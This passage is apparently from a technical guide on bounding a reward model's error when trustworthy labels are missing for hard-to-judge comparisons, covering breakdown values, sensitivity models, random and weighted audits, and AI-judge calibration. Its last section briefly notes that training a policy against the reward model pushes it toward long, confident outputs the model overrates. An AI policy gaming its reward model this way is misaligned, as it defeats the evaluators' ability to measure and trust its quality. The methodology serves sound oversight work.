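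$$\text{A's overall error} \;\le\; 6.4\% + 0.2 \times \Gamma \times 8\%$$

| Largest ratio allowed ($\Gamma$) | A's error on unsupported cases, at most | A's overall error, at most | B's overall error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 16% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 24% | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 40% | 14.4% | 19.8% |
| 6 | 48% | 16.0% | 22.0% |

A meets the 15% limit as long as its error on unsupported cases is no higher than 43%, which is about 5.4 times its error on supported cases. This ratio is A's breakdown value, the largest value of the sensitivity parameter at which A is sure to meet the limit. B needs an error of 31% or less on unsupported cases, so its breakdown value is only 2.8. A model may still meet the limit when the parameter is above its breakdown value, but the developer can no longer be sure that it does.

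Most analyses start with assumptions and end with a conclusion. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, start with the conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that support it. Their method can relax two assumptions at once. For example, the developer may also doubt some of the supported labels. If up to a share $\lambda$ of those labels are wrong, A's true error on supported cases could be as high as $8\% + \lambda$, and A is certain to pass only if

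$$\text{A's error on unsupported cases} \;\le\; 43\% - 4\lambda$$

The limit falls to 39% if 1% of the supported labels are wrong, and to 23% if 5% are wrong. Each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowers the limit by four points because there are four times as many supported cases as unsupported ones. Masten and Poirier call a boundary like this a breakdown frontier.

The 43% figure also has sampling error. Masten and Poirier use one-sided confidence limits because the main risk is overstating how much a conclusion can withstand. The 95% lower limit is 41% with 8,000 supported labels, and would be about 30% with only 200.

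### What each parameter assumes about evaluators

A limit on the ratio or the difference between error rates on unsupported and supported cases bounds how badly the reward model does where evaluators can't judge, without assuming anything about why they can't. Measured by the difference, A can be up to 35 percentage points worse on unsupported cases and still pass, and B can be up to 20 points worse. Ratios can make accurate models look safer than they are. A model with 1% error on supported cases would have a breakdown ratio of 71, about 13 times A's, although the highest error it could have on unsupported cases and still pass is 71%, less than twice A's 43%.

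The marginal sensitivity model limits how strongly the chance of a label depends on whether the reward model is wrong. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) credits it to the statistician Zhiqiang Tan. In the notation used for missing labels, where $R=1$ means that a comparison has a trustworthy label and $Y=1$ that the reward model gets it wrong, the model assumes

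$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{P(R=1 \mid X, Y)\,/\,P(R=0 \mid X, Y)}{P(R=1 \mid X)\,/\,P(R=0 \mid X)} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

Under this assumption, once we know a comparison's recorded features, learning that A got it wrong can change the odds that evaluators could label it by a factor of at most $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda = 1$, labels are missing at random. If $\Lambda$ is large, evaluators may be unable to label exactly those comparisons where a convincing mistake fools A.

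In the running example, the odds that a comparison is supported are 8,000 to 2,000, or 4. If A is wrong on 43% of unsupported cases, it makes 640 errors on supported cases and 860 on unsupported ones. Among A's errors, the odds are 640 to 860, or 0.74, which is lower by a factor of 5.4. The breakdown value is the same as for the ratio of error rates because the two limits are related. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses Bayes' rule to prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, a limit of $\Lambda$ on the odds implies the same limit on the ratio.

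An older model by Paul Rosenbaum compares the odds of a label for the comparisons that A gets wrong with the odds for those it gets right. An error of 43% corresponds to 8.7 on this scale and 5.4 on the $\Lambda$ scale. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) shows that the Rosenbaum value always lies between $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda^2$. A breakdown value is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which scale it uses.

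Strictly, the marginal sensitivity model compares cases with the same recorded features and requires each to have some chance of getting a label, which unsupported cases don't have. The calculation above avoids this problem by ignoring features, but $\Lambda$ then has to cover every difference between short factual questions and long proofs.

A third approach is to assume monotonicity, meaning that the reward model's error never falls as comparisons get harder to judge. This is plausible if A learned from evaluators and picked up their blind spots, so that comparisons that are hard for them are also hard for A. It could be false if some proofs are hard for evaluators only because the proofs are too long to read in the time available, and length doesn't make A less accurate.

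Monotonicity gives only a lower bound on the error for unsupported cases. A's error in the hardest quarter of supported cases was 13%, so its error on unsupported cases must be at least 13%, but could be 100%. A's overall error is then between 9.0% and 26.4%. Monotonicity can show that a model fails but never that it passes. For example, a model with 14% error on supported cases, and 25% on the hardest quarter of them, would have an overall error of at least 11.2% + 5% = 16.2%.

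| Assumption | Breakdown value for A | Breakdown value for B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the ratio of error rates | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Limit on the difference between error rates | 35 points | 20 points |
| Limit on the odds of a label (marginal sensitivity model) | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Error never falls with difficulty | none | none |

### A general framework, tested on bank loans

Rambachan and colleagues developed their framework for algorithms that predict outcomes people observe only selectively. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant would default only if it makes the loan. The framework centres on the gap between unlabelled and labelled cases with the same features $x$:

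$$\delta(x) = P(Y=1 \mid R=0, X=x) - P(Y=1 \mid R=1, X=x)$$

The researcher chooses a lower and an upper limit for this gap. If both are zero, labels are missing at random. If the limits are as wide as possible, the result is the worst-case interval. Let $\mu(x)$ be the error rate among labelled cases and $\pi_0(x)$ the share of cases without a label. The error rate among all cases with features $x$ is then

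$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = \mu(x) + \pi_0(x)\,\delta(x)$$

We bound the overall error by substituting each of the two limits for $\delta(x)$ and averaging over all cases. If we treat the 10,000 comparisons as one group and allow a gap of up to 35 percentage points, the upper bound for A is 8% + 0.2 × 35% = 15%, as before.

The limits on $\delta(x)$ can come from an assumed ratio, an instrument, or a proxy, which is an imperfect measure of the outcome that is available for every case. A developer could use ordinary evaluators' labels as a proxy by assuming that they are right equally often on supported and unsupported cases. In the earlier example, where A disagreed with 25% of such labels, a reliability of exactly 70% would raise the lower limit on A's error from 0 to 5% and leave the upper limit at 55%. But equal reliability is a strong assumption, since evaluators are least reliable on unsupported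 cases.

To estimate the bounds, Rambachan and colleagues split the data. On one part, they use machine learning to estimate $\mu(x)$ and the chance of a label, $\pi_1(x)$. On another part, they correct the estimated error rate with the outcomes they can observe:

$$\phi_i = \mu(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\pi_1(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \mu(X_i)\big)$$

The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates, so it is small if both are fairly accurate. In simulations with 5,000 cases and 500 features, the method's mean squared error was 1.9% larger than that of an ideal procedure given the true probabilities. A simpler method without the split or the correction did 18.4% worse than the ideal.

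The researchers then studied 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Applicants who turned down an offer may have had a better one from another bank, which Commonwealth Bank's records would not show. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were between 1 and $\Gamma$ times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same record.

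With $\Gamma = 1$, the mean squared error of a standard credit score was 0.143. With $\Gamma = 2$, it could be from 0.138 to 0.182. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applicants, replacing the standard score with one built for $\Gamma = 2$ would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

The score was less accurate for people with below-median incomes, with a mean squared error of 0.169 compared with 0.136 for the others. This finding has a breakdown value of 1.69, meaning that it holds unless unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same record. There was also a small difference in how well the score ranked applicants within each income group, but it was much less robust, and the ranges for the two groups already overlapped at $\Gamma = 1.25$.

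A's breakdown ratio of 5.4 is not comparable with the bank's 1.69, so the higher number is not necessarily more reassuring. The bank's ratio applies to people with the same recorded features, who are unlikely to differ enormously, while the developer's has to cover the difference between easy questions and long proofs. The framework also requires every kind of case to have some chance of a label, so it can't estimate $\mu(x)$ for unsupported cases. The developer has to use an error rate from supported cases instead, and the result depends on which one they choose. Using A's 13% error on the hardest supported quarter lowers the breakdown ratio from 5.4 to 3.3.

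### A comparison that needs no parameter

Some conclusions hold whatever the missing labels are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people, such as whether to grant bail. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative improves its fairness or its accuracy for either group without worsening another of these three measures. In the paper's main result on missing labels, fairness means the two groups receive "yes" at similar rates.

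One way to check whether an existing algorithm could be improved is to fill in every missing label with that algorithm's own decision. This makes the algorithm look as good as possible against any challenger, so a challenger that still beats it would also beat it under any other values of the missing labels. It is also possible to construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

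The worst-case comparison of A and B used the same logic. Filling in the missing labels with B's preferences favours B most, and A still makes 40 fewer errors, so the developer can prefer A without choosing a sensitivity parameter.

This count works for any two models, but the general theorems exclude types of cases that have no labels. To show that A meets the 15% limit, the developer still has to argue that its error on unsupported cases is below 43%.

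### Justifying the parameter

*Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) acknowledges that finding a justifiable range for a sensitivity parameter is hard. A common aid is benchmarking, in which researchers leave out some of their recorded data and measure how much difference that makes. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds this into the analysis by assuming that unmeasured confounding is at most a chosen multiple of measured confounding.

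For A, the developer could compare the hardest quarter of supported cases, which has an error of 13%, with the other three quarters, which average 6.3%. The measured gap is 6.7 percentage points. A passes as long as the gap between unsupported and supported cases is at most 35 points, about five times the measured gap.

Benchmarking shows how large such gaps can be, but not whether the developer could have seen this one coming. The hidden-band test measures that directly:

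1. Sort the supported cases into bands by how hard they are to judge. A's error rates are 4%, 6%, 9% and 13%.
2. Hide the hardest band and predict its error from the others. A straight line through the first three bands predicts 11.3%.
3. Measure the shortfall. The actual error is 13%, so the prediction was 1.7 points too low.
4. Extend the line through all four bands to the unsupported cases, which gives 15.5%, and add a multiple of the shortfall.

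If the developer adds the shortfall once, A's error is 17.2% on unsupported cases and 9.8% overall. A would still pass even if the prediction for unsupported cases were too low by 16 times the measured shortfall.

The developer should choose the prediction rule before looking at the hidden band. A curve that assumes steadily growing increases would have predicted exactly 13% and left no shortfall. With 2,000 comparisons per band, the shortfall also has a sampling error of about 2.3 points either way, so a cautious developer would assume a shortfall of 4 points instead of 1.7.

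Economists use a similar argument to study the effects of a policy. They often compare places with and without the policy, assuming that both would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, drop that assumption and use differences in trends before the policy to limit how large the differences could be afterwards. The guide to their software, *HonestDiD*, describes one version in which the later differences can't be much bigger than the earlier ones.

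### When the error jumps

A small shortfall can be misleading if A's error depends on whether ordinary evaluators can check a comparison. Suppose A learned from such evaluators, and gets 2% of comparisons wrong when they could have checked the decisive step and 60% wrong when they couldn't. The four bands might then look like this:

| Comparisons | Share that ordinary evaluators can't check | A's error |
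|---|---|---|
| Easiest band | 3% | 4% |
| Second band | 7% | 6% |
| Third band | 12% | 9% |
| Hardest band | 19% | 13% |
| Unsupported cases | 100% | 60% |

The error rates are the same as before, so the hidden-band test gives the same small shortfall. But A's error on unsupported cases is 60% instead of about 17%, and its overall error is 18.4%, which is above the limit. Error rose smoothly across the four bands because the mix of checkable and uncheckable comparisons changed gradually, but among unsupported cases the mix changes all at once.

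The developer can look for such a jump within the supported cases. In the hardest band, 380 of the 2,000 comparisons are too hard for ordinary evaluators, but a computer check or a specialist can settle them. A's error on those 380 alone is 60%, so A no longer looks safe. The hidden-band test did not show this because it averaged them with 1,620 comparisons that A nearly always gets right. A low error on the 380 would be better evidence of safety than a small shortfall, though the unsupported cases may still contain mistakes that no computer check or specialist has caught.

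### Is the parameter arbitrary?

A sensitivity analysis states the assumed ratio so that readers can dispute it. A developer who reports only the 8% figure has assumed a ratio of 1 without saying so. The choice of ratio is still a guess, because nobody can measure A's error on unsupported cases. A developer who wants A to pass can assume a ratio of 3, and a rival can assume 6.

The breakdown value also removes the need to agree on the parameter in advance. In *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, Duarte (2026) calculates how large a share of the population could violate an assumption before the conclusion fails. Duarte argues that this avoids a false dichotomy common in debates about assumptions, that an assumption is either defensible or not. Suppose A's error rate is 8% on most unsupported cases, but A may be wrong on every case that contains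 a convincing mistake. A passes as long as those cases make up no more than 38% of unsupported cases. A mathematician who has refereed AI-written proofs may have a useful opinion about that share, but probably not about an odds ratio.

The objection applies more strongly to the choice of scale. The same conclusion about A has a breakdown value of 3.3, 5.4 or 8.7, depending on the definition, and a developer could report whichever sounds most reassuring. A developer can avoid this problem by reporting the 43% error rate itself.

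There is also evidence about that number. In the benchmark of AI-written research reports, the best standard reward model was wrong on about 32% of pairs. If A and B both had that error rate on unsupported cases, A's overall error would be 12.8% and B's would be 15.2%, so only A would pass. The benchmark tested other models on filtered pairs, so A's true error on unsupported cases could well be higher than 32%. To overturn the conclusion, a critic would have to give reasons to think it is above 43%.

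## Collecting labels that narrow the bounds

The developer could find out whether A's error on unsupported cases is above 43% by measuring it on some of them. These cases may lack trustworthy labels mainly because judging them is so expensive. A panel of specialists given several days for each proof might reach reliable verdicts, though the developer could never afford this for all 2,000 cases.

### A random audit

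Suppose the panel audits a random 200 of the 2,000 unsupported cases and finds that A is wrong on 60 of them, or 30%. The sampling error is about 6.4 percentage points either way, so A's error on unsupported cases is between 23.6% and 36.4% at 95% confidence. This narrows the range for A's overall error from 6.4–26.4% to 11.1–13.7%, and A passes.

The audit works because every unsupported case had a one-in-ten chance of getting a trustworthy label, which restores overlap. If the specialists picked their own cases, they would probably choose proofs they found easy to judge, and the original selection problem would return.

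The number of audits needed depends mostly on how close A's error is to 43%:

| A's error on unsupported cases | Audits needed to put the 95% interval below 43% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 23 |
| 30% | 48 |
| 35% | 137 |
| 40% | 1,025 |

If A's error is 30%, 48 well-chosen labels can therefore do what 800,000 more labels on supported cases could not. This would hold even if the specialists made a few mistakes. If 12 of their 200 verdicts wrongly favoured A, its true error in the audit would be 36%, and the upper end of the interval would be 42.7%, still just below the limit.

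Cases that the specialists can't resolve are a bigger problem. Suppose they give up on 50 of the 200 and find A wrong on 45 of the other 150. That is again 30%, but the rate holds for all 200 only if A does equally well on the 50 unresolved cases. Unless we assume this, A could be wrong on anywhere from 45 to 95 of the 200, which puts its overall error between 10.9% and 15.9%. Sampling error widens this range to 9.7–17.3%, so A may or may not meet the 15% limit.

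More work on the 50 unresolved cases could help. Ignoring sampling error, A meets the limit if it made at most 86 errors in the 200 audited cases. The specialists could establish this by showing that A was right on at least 9 of the unresolved cases.

### Auditing some cases more heavily

An AI judge can give a rough verdict on all 2,000 cases, and the developer may want to audit more of the cases where it disagrees with A. Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) allows this without biasing the estimate:

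1. Use everything on record, including the judge's verdict, to predict the chance that A is wrong on each case.
2. Give each case a known chance of an audit, never zero, and draw the cases at random using those chances.
3. For each audited case, take the result (1 if A was wrong, 0 if it was right), subtract the prediction, and divide by the case's chance of an audit.
4. Add these corrections to the sum of all the predictions, then divide by the number of cases.

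As a formula, this is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(V_i) + \frac{R_i}{\varphi(V_i)}\big(Y_i - m(V_i)\big)\right]$$

where $V_i$ is the record for case $i$, $m(V_i)$ is the predicted chance that A is wrong, $\varphi(V_i)$ is the chance of an audit, $R_i$ is 1 for audited cases and 0 for others, and $Y_i$ is the audit result.

Suppose the judge disagrees with A on 500 cases and agrees on 1,500. The developer predicts that A is wrong on 60% of the disagreements and 10% of the agreements, which makes 450 errors, or 22.5%. The specialists audit 100 cases from each group, so the chance of an audit is 1/5 for disagreements and 1/15 for agreements. They find A wrong on 60 of the audited disagreements, as predicted, but on 20 of the audited agreements instead of 10. Each of the 10 extra errors represents 15 cases, so the correction adds 150 errors and raises the estimate to 600,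 or 30%.

The prediction for the agreements was badly wrong, but this did not bias the result. To see why, consider one case that A gets wrong, with a prediction of 0.1 and an audit chance of 1/15. Without an audit, it contributes 0.1 to the sum. With an audit, it contributes 0.1 + 15 × 0.9 = 13.6. On average, it contributes

$$\tfrac{14}{15}\times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{15}\times 13.6 = 1$$

which is the correct value, and any other prediction would also give an average of 1. Better predictions only make the estimate less noisy. The one condition is that the prediction for a case can't use that case's own audit result, so developers fit the prediction model on other cases.

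Rambachan and colleagues used the same kind of correction for bank loans, but they had to estimate each applicant's chance of getting a loan. In an audit, the developer sets each case's chance of being selected and so knows it exactly. But the correction fails if the specialists skip some of the selected cases. If they give up on half of the convincing wrong proofs, the real chance of a verdict on such a proof is 1/30 instead of 1/15, and the correction counts only half of these proofs.

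Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the audit chances that give the most precise estimate for a fixed budget:

$$\varphi(v) = \min\big\{1,\ \max\{\varphi_{\min},\ \lambda\sqrt{m(v)(1-m(v))}\}\big\}$$

The developer adjusts $\lambda$ until the expected number of audits fits the budget. Cases with a prediction near 50% get the most audits. The floor, $\varphi_{\min}$, matters most for hard cases, because without it a case with a prediction of zero would never get an audit. Such cases may include the convincing mistakes that fool A, the AI judge and the prediction model alike.

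Optimizing each case's chance of being audited often improves precision only slightly. In the example, auditing 100 cases from each group gives a sampling error of 6.4 points, the same as a simple random audit, because the equal split includes too few of the 1,500 agreements. The best split, about 58 disagreements and 142 agreements, reduces the error to 5.9 points. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, giving every case the same chance produced a variance only 7.7% higher than the ideal rule did. A developer who doubts the predictions can therefore use equal chances with little loss of precision.

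Ordinary 95% intervals are also unreliable if the auditor checks the result after every verdict and stops as soon as A seems to pass. In 200 simulated audits with a check after each of 3,000 cases, these intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of audits. A confidence sequence, which is a series of wider intervals that stay valid however often the result is checked, did so in 99.5%. This method requires the system under test to stay the same throughout the audit.

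### Reusing a judge's error rates

Developers often measure an AI judge's error rates once, then use them to correct its verdicts on everything else. This fails if the judge is less accurate on some kinds of work than others. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench in which one judge recognised 84% of successful attempts among the shortest third of records, but only 18% among the longest.

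Suppose this judge also accepts 10% of failed attempts, whatever their length. An agent that produces long records succeeds half the time, so the judge accepts 14% of its attempts. Correcting this with the error rates from short records gives

$$\frac{0.14-0.10}{0.84-0.10} = 5\%$$

instead of 50%. In general, if the judge accepts a share $s_0$ of successes and $f_0$ of failures in the calibration data, but $s_a$ and $f_a$ for a particular agent with true success rate $\theta$, the bias is

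$$\frac{\theta(s_a-s_0)+(1-\theta)(f_a-f_0)}{s_0-f_0}$$

Collecting more calibration data of the same kind would not reduce it. Ameur and colleagues compared this correction with random audits on four partly simulated agents, using the same attempts for every method:

| Method | Largest bias for any agent | 95% intervals that contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge error rates for every agent | 24.5 points | 1.6% |
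| AIPW, equal audit chances | under 0.3 points | 93.9% |
| AIPW, more audits where predictions were uncertain | under 0.3 points | 95.0% |

Ranking the four agents with the reused error rates never gave the correct order in 250 runs, although those rates were exactly right for the calibration data.

Measuring separate error rates for each kind of attempt is better in principle but needs a lot of data. When Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 kinds by length, task type and tool use, 600 calibration labels adequately covered kinds that made up only 21% of the target attempts. Even 4,800 labels covered only 80%, and the average error was 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the target attempts gave an average error of about 2 points.

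If some kinds of case have no calibration data, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range. In one of their examples, such cases made up 20% of the total and the rest contributed 44.5 percentage points to the success rate, so the overall rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%. As with the worst-case bound, the range is as wide as the share of unmeasured cases. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge was as accurate on long records as on short ones gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

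These results are strong evidence against reusing error rates, but the sizes of the biases come from simulated judges and agents. The audits also treat expert verdicts as correct, which is much safer for completed web tasks than for research-level proofs.

### Evaluators with different labelling habits

A developer who hasn't run an audit may still have useful data if comparisons were assigned to evaluators at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea for decisions such as bail, where the outcome is missing for everyone a judge detains. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty for AI systems today, where the available data come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

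Judges can decide similar cases very differently. The economist Emily Leslie and co-authors recount a 1932 study in New Jersey, where the harshest judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to them and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%. Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of a similar 100. An algorithm can choose 10 more people to detain from the 90 the lenient judge released. The remaining 80 were all released, so their outcomes are known, and researchers can compare the algorithm's failures with the stricter judge's.

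For reward models, the evaluator assigned to a comparison can serve as an instrument. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) combines the decision-makers' worst-case ranges by keeping only the values that lie in all of them. This is the same method as in the earlier example with time limits, but applied separately to each kind of case.

This is especially useful when evaluators have different specialities. Suppose a team of algebraists and a team of geometers each receive a random half of 1,000 algebra proofs and 1,000 geometry proofs:

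| Team and subject | Share labelled | Share where the team found the reward model wrong | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraists, algebra | 90% | 14% | 14–24% |
| Algebraists, geometry | 30% | 3% | 3–73% |
| Geometers, algebra | 30% | 2% | 2–72% |
| Geometers, geometry | 90% | 20% | 20–30% |

The overlap within each subject is 14–24% for algebra and 20–30% for geometry, so the overall error is between 17% and 27%. A developer who had not recorded the subjects would see two teams that each labelled 60% of their proofs, and could only place the error between 11% and 48.5%.

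Getting a single number instead of a range requires a much stronger assumption. For two groups of evaluators, Chen, Li and Mao analyse a formula that divides the difference in errors found by the difference in comparisons labelled. In the time-limit example, the formula gives 20%, the error rate on the 300 extra comparisons, because it assumes that all the others are similar. The true error rate was 25%. Chen and colleagues consider assumptions of this kind too strong for many real uses. In their tests on home loans with simulated loan officers, classifiers trained on the ranges beat those trained on single estimates, even where the stronger assumption held.

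In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that almost no outcomes are missing. No such judge exists, so they extrapolate from judges with high release rates. In the time-limit example, a straight line through the measured errors of 8.3% and 14% would reach 21.6% if evaluators labelled everything. This is closer to 25%, but it requires extrapolating from a labelling rate of 60% to 100%. The method is much safer if some evaluators already label nearly every comparison they receive.

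Whether a released defendant returns to court doesn't depend on which judge released them, but an evaluator decides both whether to label a comparison and what the label is. The exclusion restriction can therefore fail for preference labels if some evaluators are more careless than others. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, cite evidence that differences in skill account for about 40% of the variation in how readily radiologists make a diagnosis.

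Verdict rates can't show which judges are careless. In an example from *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, 600 of 1,000 defendants are negligent, and three judges decide 95%, 70% and 55% of cases correctly. They find 59%, 54% and 51% of the defendants liable, respectively, so the most accurate judge looks the harshest.

The developer can avoid much of this problem by having one randomly assigned evaluator decide whether a comparison can be judged, and then having a common panel label every comparison that passes. If there are many evaluators, the developer should also leave each comparison out when calculating the labelling rate of the evaluator assigned to it. Otherwise some of the original selection bias returns, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain.

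Random assignment provides no information about comparisons that every evaluator declines. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) proposes filling in missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision, provided that the consistency comes from expertise. With long proofs, the consistency could equally come from a shared blind spot.

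### Combining human and AI labels

Several methods combine a few human labels with many from an AI judge. They differ mainly in what they assume stays the same between cases with human labels and cases without them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare these assumptions in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Suppose the developer has human labels only for the hardest supported cases, where A is wrong 13% of the time. On those cases, an AI judge flags 70% of A's mistakes and 10% of its correct rankings. The developer then uses the judge on the unsupported cases, where A's true error is 30%. The table gives the estimates if the judge is equally accurate on the unsupported cases, and if it instead flags only 40% of A's mistakes.

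| Method | What it assumes about hard cases | Judge equally accurate | Judge flags only 40% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge flags as many cases as A gets wrong | 28% | 19% |
| Human labels alone | A makes as many mistakes as on supported cases | 13% | 13% |
| Difference estimator | The gap between the judge's rate and the human rate is the same | 23% | 14% |
| Conditional calibration | A flag is just as likely to mean a real mistake | 18% | 14% |
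| Error-rate correction | The judge catches the same share of mistakes and gives the same share of false alarms | 30% | 15% |
| AIPW with a random audit of hard cases | The auditors' verdicts are correct | 30% | 30% |

Lee and colleagues recommend the error-rate correction because it still works when A makes more mistakes on the new cases. But if the judge also gets worse, as AI judges often do on hard cases, every method that relies on labels from supported cases gives an estimate far below 30%. The difference estimator, used in prediction-powered inference, would work if its human labels came from a random sample of the hard cases, and would then be the same as AIPW with equal audit probabilities.

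AI labels may not save human work even when the assumptions hold. According to Lee and colleagues' formulas, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses must be right at least 85% of the time before correcting its verdicts can be more precise than using the human labels alone. At 90% accuracy, the correction is more precise only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, was accurate enough.

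*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses AI verdicts to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. If A's error on unsupported cases were exactly 43%, a judge that flags 70% of mistakes and 10% of correct rankings would flag 10% + 0.6 × 43% = 35.8% of all cases. Suppose the judge flags 28% of the 2,000, and the developer estimated its error rates from the audit of 200. To allow for chance, the test requires a flag rate below 30.7%, so A passes. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, any flag rate below 34.0% would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these error rates the "Oracle Gap".

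In this example, the developer would do better without the judge. With the 200 human verdicts alone, A's error is 3.7 standard errors below the limit, compared with 2.5 for the test that uses the judge.

The same kind of correction can be part of training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons. They calculate the usual loss on a large set of AI labels, then subtract an estimate of the bias:

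$$\text{corrected loss} = \text{loss on AI labels} - \text{average of } w_i\,\big(\text{loss with AI label} - \text{loss with human label}\big)$$

The average is over comparisons that have both human and AI labels. The weight $w_i$ is larger for responses that are more common in the AI-labelled set than in the human-labelled one. Since the loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a developer could probably correct a reward model's loss in the same way.

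Xia and colleagues assume that the human labels are accurate, that the prompts in both sets come from the same distribution, and that the human-labelled responses cover the kinds found in the AI-labelled set. A developer with human labels for short questions and AI labels for long proofs would violate the second assumption, and reweighting the responses could not fix that. Their method performed nearly as well as training on clean labels in tests on film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue, all of which are much easier to judge than a research-level proof.

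### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

Some tasks need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can choose the right answer. But a cardiologist may be able to say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial labels.

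Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers and a different specialist for each. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether their answer is the right one. If they say no, this rules out one wrong answer. Let $q$ be the share of these questions on which the AI system avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. Its accuracy is then

$$(K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four possible answers, an AI system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 90% − 2 = 70%. Each partial label contains less information than a full one, so the developer needs $1 + (K-2)/\text{accuracy}$ partial labels to match the precision of one full label. That is 3.9 partial labels in this example. With 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%, the developer needs 71.

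The formula works only if the developer chooses the specialist at random. If the developer always asked the specialist who seemed most relevant, specialists would more often rule out plausible wrong answers. The AI system is also more likely to choose those answers, so the formula would underestimate its accuracy. The formula also assumes that specialists are right when they rule out an answer, even on hard cases. Yin and colleagues created their partial labels from known answers, so their experiments don't show how often real specialists would be wrong.

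The formula needs at least three possible answers, so it doesn't apply directly to a comparison between two responses. Partial labels can still narrow the bounds. Suppose the ideal judge ranks a valid proof above an invalid one and has no preference between two invalid proofs. If a specialist finds a fatal gap in the proof that A ranked lower, A can't be wrong about that pair, even if nobody has checked the other proof. Nine such findings among the 50 unresolved cases would lower the upper end of A's range from 15.9% to 15.0%, ignoring sampling error.

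### Spending the label budget

The developer should start with a small random audit of the unsupported cases, then check whether sampling error or unresolved cases contribute more to the remaining range. In the audit with 50 unresolved cases, those cases account for 5 percentage points of the range and sampling error for about 2.5. Auditing 100 more cases, with the same share unresolved, would narrow the range by about 0.5 points, while resolving 10 of the 50 would narrow it by 1 point. Resolving a difficult case is therefore worth up to about 20 times the cost of auditing a new one.

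If nearly all the audited cases have clear verdicts, the developer should audit more cases instead, giving those with uncertain predictions a higher chance of selection and all others at least a set minimum chance. They can stop once the whole range is on one side of the limit, as long as they use a confidence sequence or chose the sample size in advance.

No sampling scheme can help with cases that nobody can judge. If nobody can judge a quarter of the unsupported cases, auditing all 2,000 would still leave 500 unresolved and A's range 5 points wide. If nobody can judge any of them, the range would stay at 6.4–26.4% however many were audited. The developer would then need a new way of judging, such as translating the proofs into Lean, rather than more labels.

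## Using the bounds when a policy is trained against the reward model

Reward model A passed the random audit with an overall error of 11.1–13.7%. That range holds for comparisons like the 10,000 in the test set, of which 20% are unsupported. But the developer wants to train a policy against A, which will change what the policy writes. If long, confident proofs get high scores, the policy will write more of them, even for prompts where a short, checkable answer would be enough.

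Suppose the unsupported share rises to 50% and A's error on supported cases stays at 8%. The supported cases then contribute 4 percentage points of error and the unsupported ones anywhere from 0 to 50, so the worst-case bound is 4–54%. The other results change too:

| | 20% unsupported | 50% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound on A's error | 6.4–26.4% | 4–54% |
| A's error according to the audit | 11.1–13.7% | 15.8–22.2% |
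| Highest error on unsupported cases at which A passes | 43% | 22% |
| A's advantage over B | 0.4 to 4.4 points | −3.5 to 6.5 points |

On the audit's figures, A now fails the 15% limit and is no longer certain to beat B, although its error within each group is unchanged. These figures are probably optimistic, because training favours outputs that A scores too highly, which is likely to raise A's error within each group.

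### Why a low average error does not limit harm

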